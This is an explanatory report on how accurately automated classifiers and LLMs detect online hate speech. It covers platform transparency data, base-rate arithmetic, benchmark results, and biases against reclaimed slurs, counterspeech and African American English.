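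Even within one company, the figures depend on what is counted. TikTok's total for the second half of 2025 included comments for the first time, so it can't be compared with earlier totals. The automated share was 93.8% in TikTok's EU figures, which include comments, livestreams, ads and product listings, but lower in its report on videos worldwide. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, the company removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, 152.6 million (87%) of them through automated detection.

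Like the proactive rate, the automated share covers only content that a company acted on, so it doesn't fall when more hate speech stays online unnoticed. A platform can raise its proactive rate by making its reporting button harder to find, because fewer users will then report a post before the software finds it. Park and colleagues note that Facebook acted on 14.6 million pieces of hate speech in the first half of 2024, while X received 66.9 million user reports of hate speech. Neither number measures how much hate speech is on the platform, because the first depends on how thoroughly Facebook searched and how it defined hate speech, and the second includes mistaken reports and repeated reports of the same post.

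Precision has a different weakness, because the company judges its own decisions. TikTok's finding that 97.6% of its automated decisions were accurate is based on its own interpretation of its rules. If a classifier learned from labels that treat a reclaimed slur as an attack, and reviewers follow the same guidance, they will count the wrongful removal as correct. The rules can also change. After January 2025, a Meta system that left up a post calling gay people mentally ill was correct under Meta's rules, but the same decision would have been an error a few months earlier.

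Measured prevalence can change when reviewers label samples differently. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the increase to better training and new procedures for the reviewers who label its samples, not to more nudity. Quarterly averages can also hide short-lived problems. Meta's mistake rate was steady over the same quarter, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives.

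Platforms and specialists can disagree about which posts are illegal hate speech. In an outside test between early November and mid-December 2025, 41 organisations with expertise in illegal hate speech sent platforms 3,356 notices about posts they considered illegal. The platforms removed 60.6% of the reported content and reviewed 57.7% of the notices within 24 hours, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). The most common grounds were anti-Muslim hatred, hatred based on sexual orientation, and xenophobia.

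The platforms didn't necessarily get the other 39.4% wrong. According to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), every company tested except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors, and many of the errors seem to have arisen because the organisations used the wrong reporting channel. The Commission also changed its method so much that the results can't be compared with those of earlier tests. The exercise measures how platforms respond to notices, so it can't show whether a person or a machine handled them. Still, it covers hate speech specifically, and people outside the companies chose the posts, which is true of few other figures in this area.

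### Two EU reporting systems, two sets of numbers

The EU has tried to make platforms' figures comparable. Under the DSA, platforms submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database and also publish reports with totals. In February 2026 they published the first reports to use a common template. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the template helps researchers and regulators hold platforms accountable. The database and the reports should largely describe the same decisions, so each can be used to check the other.

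Trujillo and colleagues made that check for eight large platforms, using the 630 million records submitted for the second half of 2025. Among other things, they compared the number of actions each company took on its own initiative under its own rules. These counts cover all violations, not just hate speech.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
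| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |

For Facebook and Instagram, the totals in the reports and the database agree fairly well. TikTok's report contains about 90 million more actions than the database, and neither total matches the 112 million removals in its public summary, though removals are only one kind of moderation action. YouTube's report contains more than 170 times as many actions on users' content as the database does. Its two totals for ads nearly match, at about 48 to 49 million, so a researcher who studied YouTube through the database would mostly be studying ads.

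The records on automation are worse. In the database, 91% of TikTok's decisions are fully automated, close to the company's own figure of 93.8%. But Facebook and Instagram marked no records as fully automated, although their reports describe extensive automated moderation. Anyone who relied on the database would conclude that a person takes part in every decision at Meta. Pinterest described 99% of its decisions in the database as partly automated but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere.

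Some of this may come from honest disagreement about what "automated" means. Suppose a moderator decides that a cartoon is racist and adds it to a matching bank, and software deletes 10,000 copies. One company could report 10,000 fully automated removals because nobody looked at the copies. Another could call them partly automated because a person judged the original. Trujillo and colleagues think several of the inconsistencies come from differences like this, and they ask the Commission for more exact definitions.

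The platforms' accuracy figures need the same caution. Companies use a common template to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated systems, and most reported nearly perfect results. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, after rounding, and 52% recall. Both can be true because violations are so rare that missing almost half of them barely lowers accuracy, so only the recall figure helps show how much the system could prevent.

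TikTok reported a recall of 93.8%, the same as its automated share. The most likely explanation is that TikTok used one number for both, dividing the violations its machines acted on by all the violations it found. True recall would divide by all violations, including those nobody found. If 1,000 posts broke the rules and TikTok found 200, of which machines handled 188, the reported figure would be 94% but true recall would be about 19%.

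YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for ads. Taken literally, its automated systems miss more than 998 of every 1,000 violations in users' content but catch nearly all of those in ads. A gap that large is more likely to come from counting the two differently than from a real difference in performance. YouTube also reported a precision of 86% for users' content, lower than TikTok's 97.6% or Facebook's 96%, but the platforms approached the template so differently that it would be rash to infer that YouTube's systems are the least precise.

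Under the template, platforms should also report these measures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which would help show whether automation works as well in Maltese as in German. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube broke the figures down by country instead, and Pinterest provided no breakdown.

A well-formatted report did not guarantee good data. Trujillo and colleagues scored each platform's reporting out of five, and X received 4.67 for its report, level with Facebook and Instagram, but 1.00 for its database records. It had submitted almost no records in the first 56 days of the period. They suspect that separate teams produce the report and the records. X also extensively redacts its moderation figures in the reports that platforms send to EU regulators about the risks of their services, according to Tech Policy Press, which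 found that none of the platforms appeared fully open about its data and calculations.

New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act comes closer to requiring the missing number. It covers how large platforms handle hateful conduct, among other categories. The text published by the New York State Senate requires companies to report how they flagged content and how they acted on it, with separate entries for employees or contractors and for AI software. Platforms have begun to file these reports twice a year, but each company chooses its own metrics, so *New York Terms-of-Service reports*, a catalogue of the filings, warns against comparing one company's figures with another's.

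## Is automated detection accurate enough to act alone?

When a platform reports that its automated decisions are nearly always right, it has usually measured their accuracy itself. Any outside check has to account for how rare hate speech is, because a system can judge almost every post correctly and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags.

### The arithmetic of rare events

At the average prevalence that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, 0.29%, a million posts include 2,900 hateful ones and 997,100 harmless ones. A system with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 2,610 of the hateful posts, miss 290, and flag 9,971 harmless ones. Its precision would be about 21%, meaning that only about a fifth of its 12,581 flags would be correct. A platform that let this system remove posts by itself would delete nearly four harmless posts for each hateful one.

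The same system can look far better or worse than this depending on where it is tested. In the table, recall stays at 90% and the false-positive rate at 1%, and only the share of hateful posts among the million posts changes.

| Share of posts that are hateful | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
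| 0.60% (French tweets) | 5,400 | 9,940 | 35% |
| 0.29% (average of eight languages) | 2,610 | 9,971 | 21% |
| 0.11% (Portuguese tweets) | 990 | 9,989 | 9% |

Researchers typically test academic models on curated datasets, where hate speech is more common and less ambiguous than on a real platform. A model with a published precision above 90% can therefore be wrong about most of the posts it flags in live traffic.

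To find out how low the false-positive rate would have to be, write π for prevalence, r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and p for precision. Then:

p = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Solving for f gives:

f = r × π/(1 − π) × (1 − p)/p

Suppose 0.29% of posts are hate speech, and a system must catch 90% of them (recall) while keeping 90% of its flags correct (precision). In a million posts, 2,900 are hate speech, and the system catches 2,610. For those to make up 90% of all flags, it can wrongly flag at most 290 of the 997,100 harmless posts, which is about 0.03%, or one in every 3,400.

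The accuracy required depends on how many wrongful removals a platform will accept. To reach 50% precision, a system could wrongly flag no more than one in about 380 harmless posts. For 99%, the limit would be one in about 38,000. A target of 90% would still allow many errors. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that people posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages they studied. A system with 90% recall and 90% precision would have caught about 202,000 of them each day and wrongly flagged about 22,000 other tweets.

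A limit of one error in 3,400 is somewhat easier to meet than it sounds, because most harmless posts look nothing like hate speech and a usable classifier won't flag them. Suppose that 2% of the harmless posts, about 20,000 in the million, contain insults, slurs or talk of violence that could confuse a system, and that all its errors fall on those. It could then misjudge 290 of the 20,000, or about one in 69, and stay within the limit. That is a more familiar target, but the system would still have to judge more than 98% of the confusing posts correctly.

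### A test on one day of tweets

Tonneau and colleagues measured how close publicly available models come. They started with all public tweets from the 24 hours beginning on September 21, 2022, about 375 million including retweets, which other researchers had collected roughly ten minutes after posting. They randomly sampled 30,000 original tweets in each of eight languages and added samples from four English-speaking countries and from tweets that attracted early engagement, for a total of 540,000. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's rules at the time. "Offensive" meant abusive or profane language that didn't target a protected group, which Twitter's hate speech rules allowed. The team's earlier paper, *HateDay* (2024), described a smaller version of the dataset, with 240,000 tweets.

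Random sampling keeps hate as rare in the test as it was on the platform, so even a very large sample contains few hateful tweets. Of the 240,000 random tweets in the eight languages, 706 were hateful, including 58 in English and 32 in Portuguese. The results for a single language are therefore based on few hateful tweets.

For each language, the researchers tested up to five of the most downloaded open-source classifiers from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They also tested the LLM GPT-5.1 and Perspective API, using the latter's score for attacks on identity instead of its general toxicity score. They ran every model without further training.

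The comparison of the classifiers uses average precision, which measures how well a model ranks posts and doesn't require a threshold. Calculating it involves sorting the posts by score, highest first, and finding the share of posts down to each hateful one that are hateful. The average of those shares is the average precision. If a list contains two hateful posts, in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. If they are in fifth and tenth place, the shares are 1/5 and 2/10, and it is 0.20. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the share of all posts that are hateful, which is close to zero.

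| Language | Hateful tweets among 30,000 | Score of a random ranking | Average precision of the best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.0060 | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.0032 | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.0011 | 0.21 |
| German | 74 | 0.0025 | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.0019 | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.0025 | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.0012 | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.0050 | 0.02 |

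The best French classifier did about 50 times better than chance, and the best Portuguese one nearly 200 times better, but chance performance was so low that their rankings were still poor. In English, an average precision of 0.11 means that most of the tweets ranked above a typical hateful tweet are not hateful. The scores are also slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best classifier for each language using the same tweets on which they reported its score.

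Perspective API was the best classifier in all eight languages. Once Jigsaw shuts it down, anyone who wants a free public classifier will have to use one that did worse in this test.

For a system that acts alone, how well it ranks posts matters less than how accurate it is at the threshold for action. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold in any of the languages that gave both high precision and high recall.

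In one of their results, about half of the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2%. In a million posts, that range would contain 32,000 posts, of which about 1,450 would be hateful. A system that removed them all would delete about 21 harmless posts for each hateful one and still miss half of the hate. The same ranking is much more useful for choosing which posts human reviewers should read first, which the researchers simulated separately.

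GPT-5.1 faced the same trade-off, catching a large share of the hateful tweets but at very low precision. Hateful tweets are so rare that a model would have to be extraordinarily good to avoid this. Suppose 0.29% of tweets are hateful, and an LLM catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Only 12% of the tweets it flags are hateful. Halving its false-positive rate to 1% raises that share to only 22%. An improvement that would look large on a test with equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets can therefore still leave most of a system's removals wrong.

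### What the models mistook for hate

The researchers read the non-hateful tweets among the 0.5% with the highest hate scores. The largest group was offensive tweets, which made up 38% of all tweets in that 0.5% on average and often outnumbered the hateful ones. These tweets use the same swearing and aggressive tone as hate speech but target a politician, a football team or a stranger in an argument.

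The 38% figure shows what the classifiers rank alongside hate, but not how often they made avoidable errors. The top 0.5% of 30,000 tweets is 150 tweets, and most of the languages had far fewer than 150 hateful tweets in the sample. English had 58, so even a perfect ranking would have filled at least 92 of the 150 places with other tweets. Still, a better model would presumably have ranked more of the hateful tweets above the insults.

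Most of the other mistakes involved tweets that quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. A man who writes "he told me people like us should be gassed" is reporting an attack on himself, but his tweet repeats nearly all the words of the attack. The rest involved tweets that would be hateful only in a particular context or with a slightly different spelling.

The team also checked whether Twitter removed the most blatant hate within ten minutes, before the tweets entered the collection. They searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases, in four languages, that call for killing members of a protected group, and chose only phrases they considered unambiguous. The search returned 90 tweets, and when the researchers read them, they found that five were real violent hate. Twitter may have deleted some real threats before the team could collect them, which would make that share look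 lower than it was. Even so, a filter that removed every tweet with one of these phrases would have been wrong about 85 of the 90 tweets that remained.

Automated systems can also miss hate that avoids obvious words, and research often neglects it. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025. Only 17 of the studies (30.4%) fully addressed implicit hate, such as coded language, sarcasm and stereotypes. More than half used transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, or LLMs themselves, so old technology doesn't fully explain the gap. Recall measured on a test with little implicit hate probably overstates how much a system would catch on a platform, where people who know the rules have a reason to avoid obvious words.

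### What the test leaves open

A platform's own system would probably perform better than the models in the Twitter test. Those models were public classifiers chosen for their popularity, and they had no access to the account histories and user reports that a platform can use. A company can also train a model on its own traffic and reviewers' decisions. The models were also tested without the conversation around each tweet, although 57% of the tweets in the language samples were replies. "They should all go back where they came from" could refer to refugees or to recalled products, and the tweet it answers would usually make clear which.

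The instructions to GPT-5.1 may also have reduced its precision. The researchers gave it one short prompt with no worked examples and asked for a single digit, 1 for hate or 0 for anything else. Without a score, an operator can't raise the threshold to reduce false positives. The prompt also listed "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as a form of hate speech. The annotators' definition, as summarised in the paper, covers direct attacks on a protected group and promoting or inciting violence against one. GPT-5.1 could therefore have followed its prompt and flagged mildly hostile tweets that the annotators correctly did not label as hate under Twitter's rules. A platform would normally write a longer policy with examples, test it and revise it.

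GPT-5.1 was a leading model when the team tested it, but stronger models have since overtaken it, so its result doesn't show the best that AI can do now. A newer model would still have to pass the same test, which is to wrongly flag no more than about one in 3,400 harmless posts in a random sample of real posts while catching most of the hate. A high score on a balanced benchmark wouldn't show that it can do this.

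Other features of the test may have made the task easier than it would be on a platform. It covered only text, and hateful images and videos are harder for an automated system to interpret. It also covered a single day. The amount of hate, its targets and its wording change during a war or an election, so a system that does well on an ordinary day could do much worse at those times.

These results are compatible with the much higher precision that TikTok and Facebook report, 97.6% and 96%. The companies' figures include many violations that are easier to recognise than hate speech. A company can also reach high precision by acting only on the posts it is surest about, which would fit Facebook's recall of 52%.

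### Meta's claim to outperform human reviewers

Human reviewers also make mistakes, so for a company deciding whether to replace them, the useful comparison may be between their accuracy and that of the automated system. In November 2026, Meta replied to a Guardian article in which employees criticised its automated moderation. It said its latest tests showed that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans "on average" and find 10% more actual violations. Dupré quotes the statement at length, and the same figures appear in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026).

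Neither the statement nor the early test results that Meta published in March mention hate speech. If the claim does hold for hate speech, it is a serious argument for automation, because keeping human reviewers would mean more wrongful removals and more missed hate speech.

An average across several kinds of violation can hide large differences. In the March results, the AI systems made over 60% fewer mistakes than people on adult sexual solicitation. If Meta had tested only two categories, with equal weight, a 60% reduction in mistakes in one and a 34% increase in the other would average out to a 13% reduction. The published average is therefore consistent with the systems being worse than people at judging hate speech, but it doesn't show that they are, because the March and November figures come from different tests.

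Meta hasn't disclosed several other things that a reader would need in order to interpret the numbers:

- How many mistakes the human reviewers made. A 13% reduction takes an error rate of 10% down to 8.7%, and one of 30% down to about 26%.
- Who the humans were. In March Meta said it compares its models with its most experienced reviewers, but the November statement refers only to "humans", who could be contractors working at speed.
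- What counts as a mistake. It might mean only wrongful removals, or also violations that the system left up.
- Who decided which answers were correct, and in which languages.

The choice of posts matters as much as any of these. Human reviewers mostly see posts that software has flagged or users have reported, and violations are much more common among those than in ordinary traffic. A test comparing AI with reviewers would naturally use the same kind of posts. Judging those is a different task from scanning everything, so Meta's claim and the Twitter results could both be true.

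Applying the claim to the earlier example shows that an AI system can outperform human reviewers and still be inaccurate. The system with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flagged 12,581 posts, of which 2,610 were hateful. Suppose human reviewers read all of these, remove 80% of the hateful ones and wrongly remove 10% of the harmless ones. They would make 2,088 correct removals and 997 wrong ones, a precision of 68%. An AI system that finds 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer wrongful removals would make 2,297 correct removals and 867 wrong ones, a precision of 73%. More than a quarter of its removals would still be wrong. The human error rates here are invented, and lower ones would give a better result.

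AI can also increase the number of decisions. Human reviewers can read only so many posts, which limits the damage from their mistakes. If AI makes review cheap enough for a platform to check ten times as many posts, a 13% lower error rate would still produce almost nine times as many mistakes. The platform would also find more hate speech, and some platforms might consider that worthwhile.

The evidence against automated detection is no firmer. Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. But staff who deal with complaints have more reason to notice failures than successes. According to the bdnews24.com report, the group Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship, recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta in the first six months of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. More people may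 have learned to report takedowns, however, and the count doesn't separate mistakes from justified removals or hate speech from other violations. Meta has the data to test its systems on a random sample of posts and publish separate results for hate speech, which would answer most of these questions.

### When people disagree about the answer

Every accuracy figure measures how well a system's decisions match labels that people supplied. If those people disagree about which posts are hateful, the figure partly measures whose opinion the system matches.

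Tonneau and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 for their annotators. Fleiss' kappa measures how much three or more people agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (P − E)/(1 − E), where P is the share of pairs of annotators who gave a tweet the same label, averaged over all the tweets, and E is the share expected if everyone assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

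Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on most tweets, because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when one label is very common. If annotators call 90% of tweets neutral, 9% offensive and 1% hateful, two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time. A kappa of 0.50 would then mean that the annotators agreed about 91% of the time. On the team's separate labels for scams, kappa averaged only 0.25 across the languages even though the annotators agreed on more than 97% of tweets. So a kappa of 0.50 doesn't mean that half of the labels are wrong. It also counts disagreements over whether a tweet is offensive or neutral, which don't affect whether the tweet counts as hate.

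The paper's supplement has a more direct measure. Of the 423 tweets that ended up with the label "hateful", all three annotators had originally chosen that label for 103, two had for 151, and only one had for 169. The labels in the last group must have come from later stages, in which annotators discussed tweets without a majority and the paper's first author checked every tweet that anyone had called hateful.

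These counts roughly indicate how well a person would do on the same test. The annotators were trained native speakers with written guidelines and regular attention checks. They made 780 of a possible 1,269 "hateful" judgments on those tweets, so a typical annotator caught about 61% of what the final labels call hate. This slightly overstates human recall, because each annotator's vote helped determine the final label. A machine with 90% recall on the same tweets would match the final labels much more closely than the annotators did. It therefore makes little sense to require near-perfect recall from an automated system.

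Doubtful labels affect precision even more, because hate is so rare. Suppose the annotators overlook hate in one of every 1,000 posts they call harmless. In a million posts, that adds about 1,000 hateful posts with the wrong label. A system that made no mistakes would flag these along with the 2,900 correctly labelled ones, so its measured precision would be only 74%. To show that a system makes only one error in 3,400 harmless posts, a researcher needs labels that are at least that reliable. Some of GPT-5.1's apparent false positives may have been hate that all three annotators missed, since the first author rechecked only tweets that at least one annotator had flagged. Researchers could find out how often this happens by having people reread the tweets that only the model flagged.

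Disagreement among annotators doesn't explain all of the classifiers' errors. The annotators agreed most on the Turkish tweets, with a kappa of 0.65, but the classifiers did worst on them. Agreement was lowest in Spanish, at 0.36, yet the best classifier had its second-highest score there. If ambiguity were the main obstacle, one would expect scores to rise roughly with agreement.

LLMs also disagree with each other. According to *xList-Hate* (2026), they often reach markedly different verdicts on the same content, which suggests that they don't share a single, stable notion of hate speech. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes call this "model-dependent moderation" in the title of a paper cited in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026). People's judgments vary with their background and group membership, while models' biases come from their training data and their developers' goals. Two models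 with the same overall accuracy can therefore remove different posts. When Meta told its staff to switch from Gemini to Muse Spark, the verdicts on some borderline posts may have changed without any change in the rules. Human reviewers also disagree about borderline posts, but their differences vary from case to case, whereas a single model applies its own reading to every similar post on the platform.

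### Would the clearest cases be safer to automate?

A platform could avoid much of this disagreement by letting a system act alone only on explicit calls for violence. Such calls depend less on context, and people find them easier to tell apart from other hate. When two annotators sorted the hateful tweets into violent and non-violent ones, their kappa was 0.65, which the researchers describe as substantial agreement. Leaving such posts online also does more harm, so more users might accept some wrongful removals to get rid of them.

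But violent hate is much rarer than hate speech in general. It made up 60 of the 240,000 random tweets, or 250 per million. To reach 90% recall and 90% precision, a system scanning a million posts would have to catch 225 of those 250 while wrongly flagging only 25 others, or about one in 40,000 harmless posts. That is nearly 12 times as strict as the requirement for all hate speech. The narrower category should also produce fewer confusing posts, since ordinary insults don't resemble violent hate, but a platform would have to test whether errors fall by a factor of 12. The search for explicit phrases found five real cases among 90 matches, which suggests that posts quoting or condemning violent hate would still be a problem.

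A platform could also give up some recall by removing only the highest-scoring violent posts. It might catch a third of all violent posts with few mistakes and leave the rest for users to report. This automation could be accurate enough to act alone, but it would leave most hate speech up.

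## Whose speech do automated systems misjudge?

Automated systems' mistakes affect some people more than others. A gay man who jokingly calls himself by an old insult and a Black woman who quotes what a stranger shouted at her on a bus both use words that appear mostly in attacks in a model's training data. A system that relies on vocabulary will tend to remove both posts. It will also tend to leave up a post that belittles disabled people in polite language, because that post may contain no such words.

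### What commercial services remove and miss

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in five services that websites can plug into their own software. They tested the services in 2024 on four labelled collections of English posts. The table covers two of these: ToxiGen, which contains implicit hate and is partly machine-written, and HateXplain, which contains short, often openly abusive posts by real people.

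| Service | Implicit hate missed | Harmless posts flagged (ToxiGen) | Explicit hate missed | Harmless posts flagged (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9% | 7.2% | 20.0% | 44.2% |
| Google | 35.5% | 39.1% | 4.0% | 76.8% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 41.1% |
| Perspective API | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 42.3% |

On the openly abusive collection, the services caught most of the hate but also flagged between 41% and 77% of the harmless posts. On implicit hate, most of them flagged fewer harmless sentences but missed far more of the hate. OpenAI's listed miss rate of 33.2% on implicit hate may be a misprint. About half of the sentences were hateful, so that miss rate would mean an accuracy of about 81%, but the accuracy listed in the study is 70.3%, which would fit a miss rate of about 54%.

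The errors also depended on which group a post was about. The services tended to flag harmless posts that mentioned Black, Jewish, Muslim or LGBTQ people. In the most extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The services more often missed hate against Asian and Latino people. Most services also missed much of the hate against disabled people, while Google's service flagged nearly every sentence that mentioned them.

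To check that the group's name was responsible, Hartmann and colleagues changed only that word in sentences, replacing a majority group with a minority one. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a platform that removes posts above 0.7, that would be enough to delete a sentence that would otherwise have scored 0.5. Words for Latino people usually lowered the score slightly. The researchers think the training data explains both results, because "gay" appears there mostly in abuse and attacks on Latino people are scarce. Friendly words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped hateful sentences pass as harmless.

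Other systems differ in which groups they protect. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* describes a test by Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes, who ran 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups through seven systems. The systems agreed most on attacks involving race, gender and sexual orientation, and least on those involving education, class and personal interests. Many hate speech rules don't cover education or personal interests, so some of that disagreement matters little. But the systems also varied widely on statements about Christians, whom nearly all such rules protect.

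### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the group it was aimed at now use among themselves without hostility. Whether the word is hostile often depends on who is speaking and to whom, which the post may not reveal.

Chance and Chang tested how well current systems distinguish reclaimed uses of slurs from other uses. They tested four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), four general-purpose LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and Perspective API. The 300 test posts came from a dataset described in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), with 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the homophobic f-word and the b-word. At least five people from the community that had reclaimed the word judged each post. By majority vote, about 59% of the uses were reclaimed.

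No system reliably agreed with the community. Across all three slurs, the systems had kappa scores between −0.10 and 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement. They did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where Llama 3 had the only positive score, 0.04. Labelling every post "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt included extra definitions. WildGuard marked every reclaimed post as harmful, but it is a tool for chatbot conversations, so this result mainly shows the danger of reusing software for another job.

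The extra definitions described reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and derogatory use as disparaging. They improved the results of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma, which received only a sentence saying that reclaimed language was allowed, improved most, and its F1 score for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. (F1 combines precision p and recall r as 2pr/(p + r), and a perfect score is 1.) Much of that gain came from ShieldGemma becoming more lenient in general, since its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Leniency helps when a system flags too much, but it also lets more real abuse through.

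The longer prompt, which included definitions, changed the models' explanations more consistently than their verdicts. The models repeated the language of the definitions whichever way they decided. "Reclamatory", a word that only the longer prompt contained, became the most distinctive term in their reasons for calling a use of the n-word *derogatory*. Defining camaraderie for a model doesn't give it the missing facts about the speaker and the audience.

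The audit probably makes the models look somewhat worse at reading than they are. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the shorter prompt left this out. The longer one included it, so some of the improvement may have come from that information rather than from the definitions. However, a platform's software often has no record of an author's group either.

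Earlier evidence is mixed on whether telling a model who is speaking helps. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), three LLMs did poorly on posts with LGBTQ slurs (F1 scores of 0.39 or less) even when the prompt identified the writer as a member of the group. They also made little use of clues inside a post, such as the phrase "some of us".

Larger models seem to do better. Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, gave models a hate speech policy and simulated social media posts that varied in the slur used, the user's demographics and other details. The larger models' decisions were close to those of 1,854 human participants, although biases remained, especially in smaller models. An earlier paper, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*,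 reported that GPT-4o's decisions reflected the norms about who may use a reclaimed slur. The same model did poorly in the audit by Chance and Chang, and the results most likely differ because the simulated posts gave information about the author.

Better models with more context should therefore reduce this error, but a platform would have to infer its users' race or sexuality, and many users would not want that. Davidson also found that some models were especially responsive to visual signs of identity, so a different profile picture might change how a model judges the same words. Members of the same community also disagree with each other. The annotators for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* answered separately whether a slur was reclaimed and whether they would want a system to report the post, because a person can understand that a use is friendly and still not want to see the word.

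### Counterspeech and accounts of racism

People who argue against a hateful claim usually have to repeat some of it. Linguists distinguish between using words and mentioning them, and a system that misses the difference will remove the reply along with the attack.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether automated systems mistake counterspeech for hate speech, using pairs of hateful statements and replies written by human experts. GPT-4 misclassified 8.9% of the replies as hate speech, give or take about five percentage points. GPT-3.5 misclassified 11.1%, and Perspective API's toxicity score 20%. GPT-4's error rate also varied with the group the reply defended: 12.2% for Jewish people, 9.1% for people of colour, 1.2% for women and 0.8% for migrants.

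The researchers also asked the models directly whether each text used or mentioned the hateful language. GPT-4 misclassified a fifth of the mentions as uses. Across hate speech and misinformation combined, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misclassified this way, compared with 4.5% of those it had classified correctly. This suggests that the confusion causes many of the wrongful flags.

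This error was fairly easy to reduce. Gligorić and colleagues wrote a prompt that explained the distinction, gave examples and told GPT-4 to reason step by step. The share of replies wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech caught fell from 80% to 77.6%. With 1,000 hateful posts and 1,000 replies, the new prompt would wrongly flag about 73 fewer replies and miss about 24 more hateful posts. Most platforms would probably accept that tradeoff. But the prompt may work less well on ordinary users' replies, because experts tend to write clear rebuttals, while ordinary users are often sarcastic or answer a slur with another insult. People could also exploit the exception by presenting their own hatred as a quotation.

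Automated systems also misjudge accounts of racism. A study of real posts on a neighbourhood-based social network found that five widely used moderation systems, including recent LLMs, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described racism they had experienced. Human users did the same. In a follow-up experiment, just seeing such posts suppressed made Black Americans think less well of the community and of their place in it.

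The people in that study were ordinary users, so it doesn't show that trained reviewers would make the same mistake. But the finding matters for a platform such as Facebook, which now waits for user reports before it looks for less severe violations. If users report posts describing racism more than other posts, those posts will reach the moderation system more often, and even an unbiased system would wrongly remove more of them.

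### Dialect

In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that a separate team later found the same bias in classifiers trained on five different datasets. Some of the bias came from the people who labelled the examples. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them which dialect it was probably written in.

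LLMs haven't eliminated the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 short messages, each written in both Standard American English and African American English. The two versions had the same meaning and differed only in features such as "ain't", "gon'" or a dropped "is". The models answered yes-or-no questions about each version up to 50 times. Eighteen of them called the African American English version toxic more often, by an average of nine percentage points.

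The test is small, and the result for toxicity is weaker than the one for professional tone, where every model showed a large and statistically significant gap. Törnberg doesn't say how many of the individual toxicity gaps were significant. The models also read the same 20 messages and probably learned from much of the same text, so they aren't independent of one another, and 18 out of 19 is weaker evidence than it looks. Toxicity is broader than what a hate speech policy covers, and the gap might shrink if the prompt counted only attacks on protected groups. Still, the models came from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China, so a platform can't expect to avoid the bias just by changing supplier.

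### Hate without slurs

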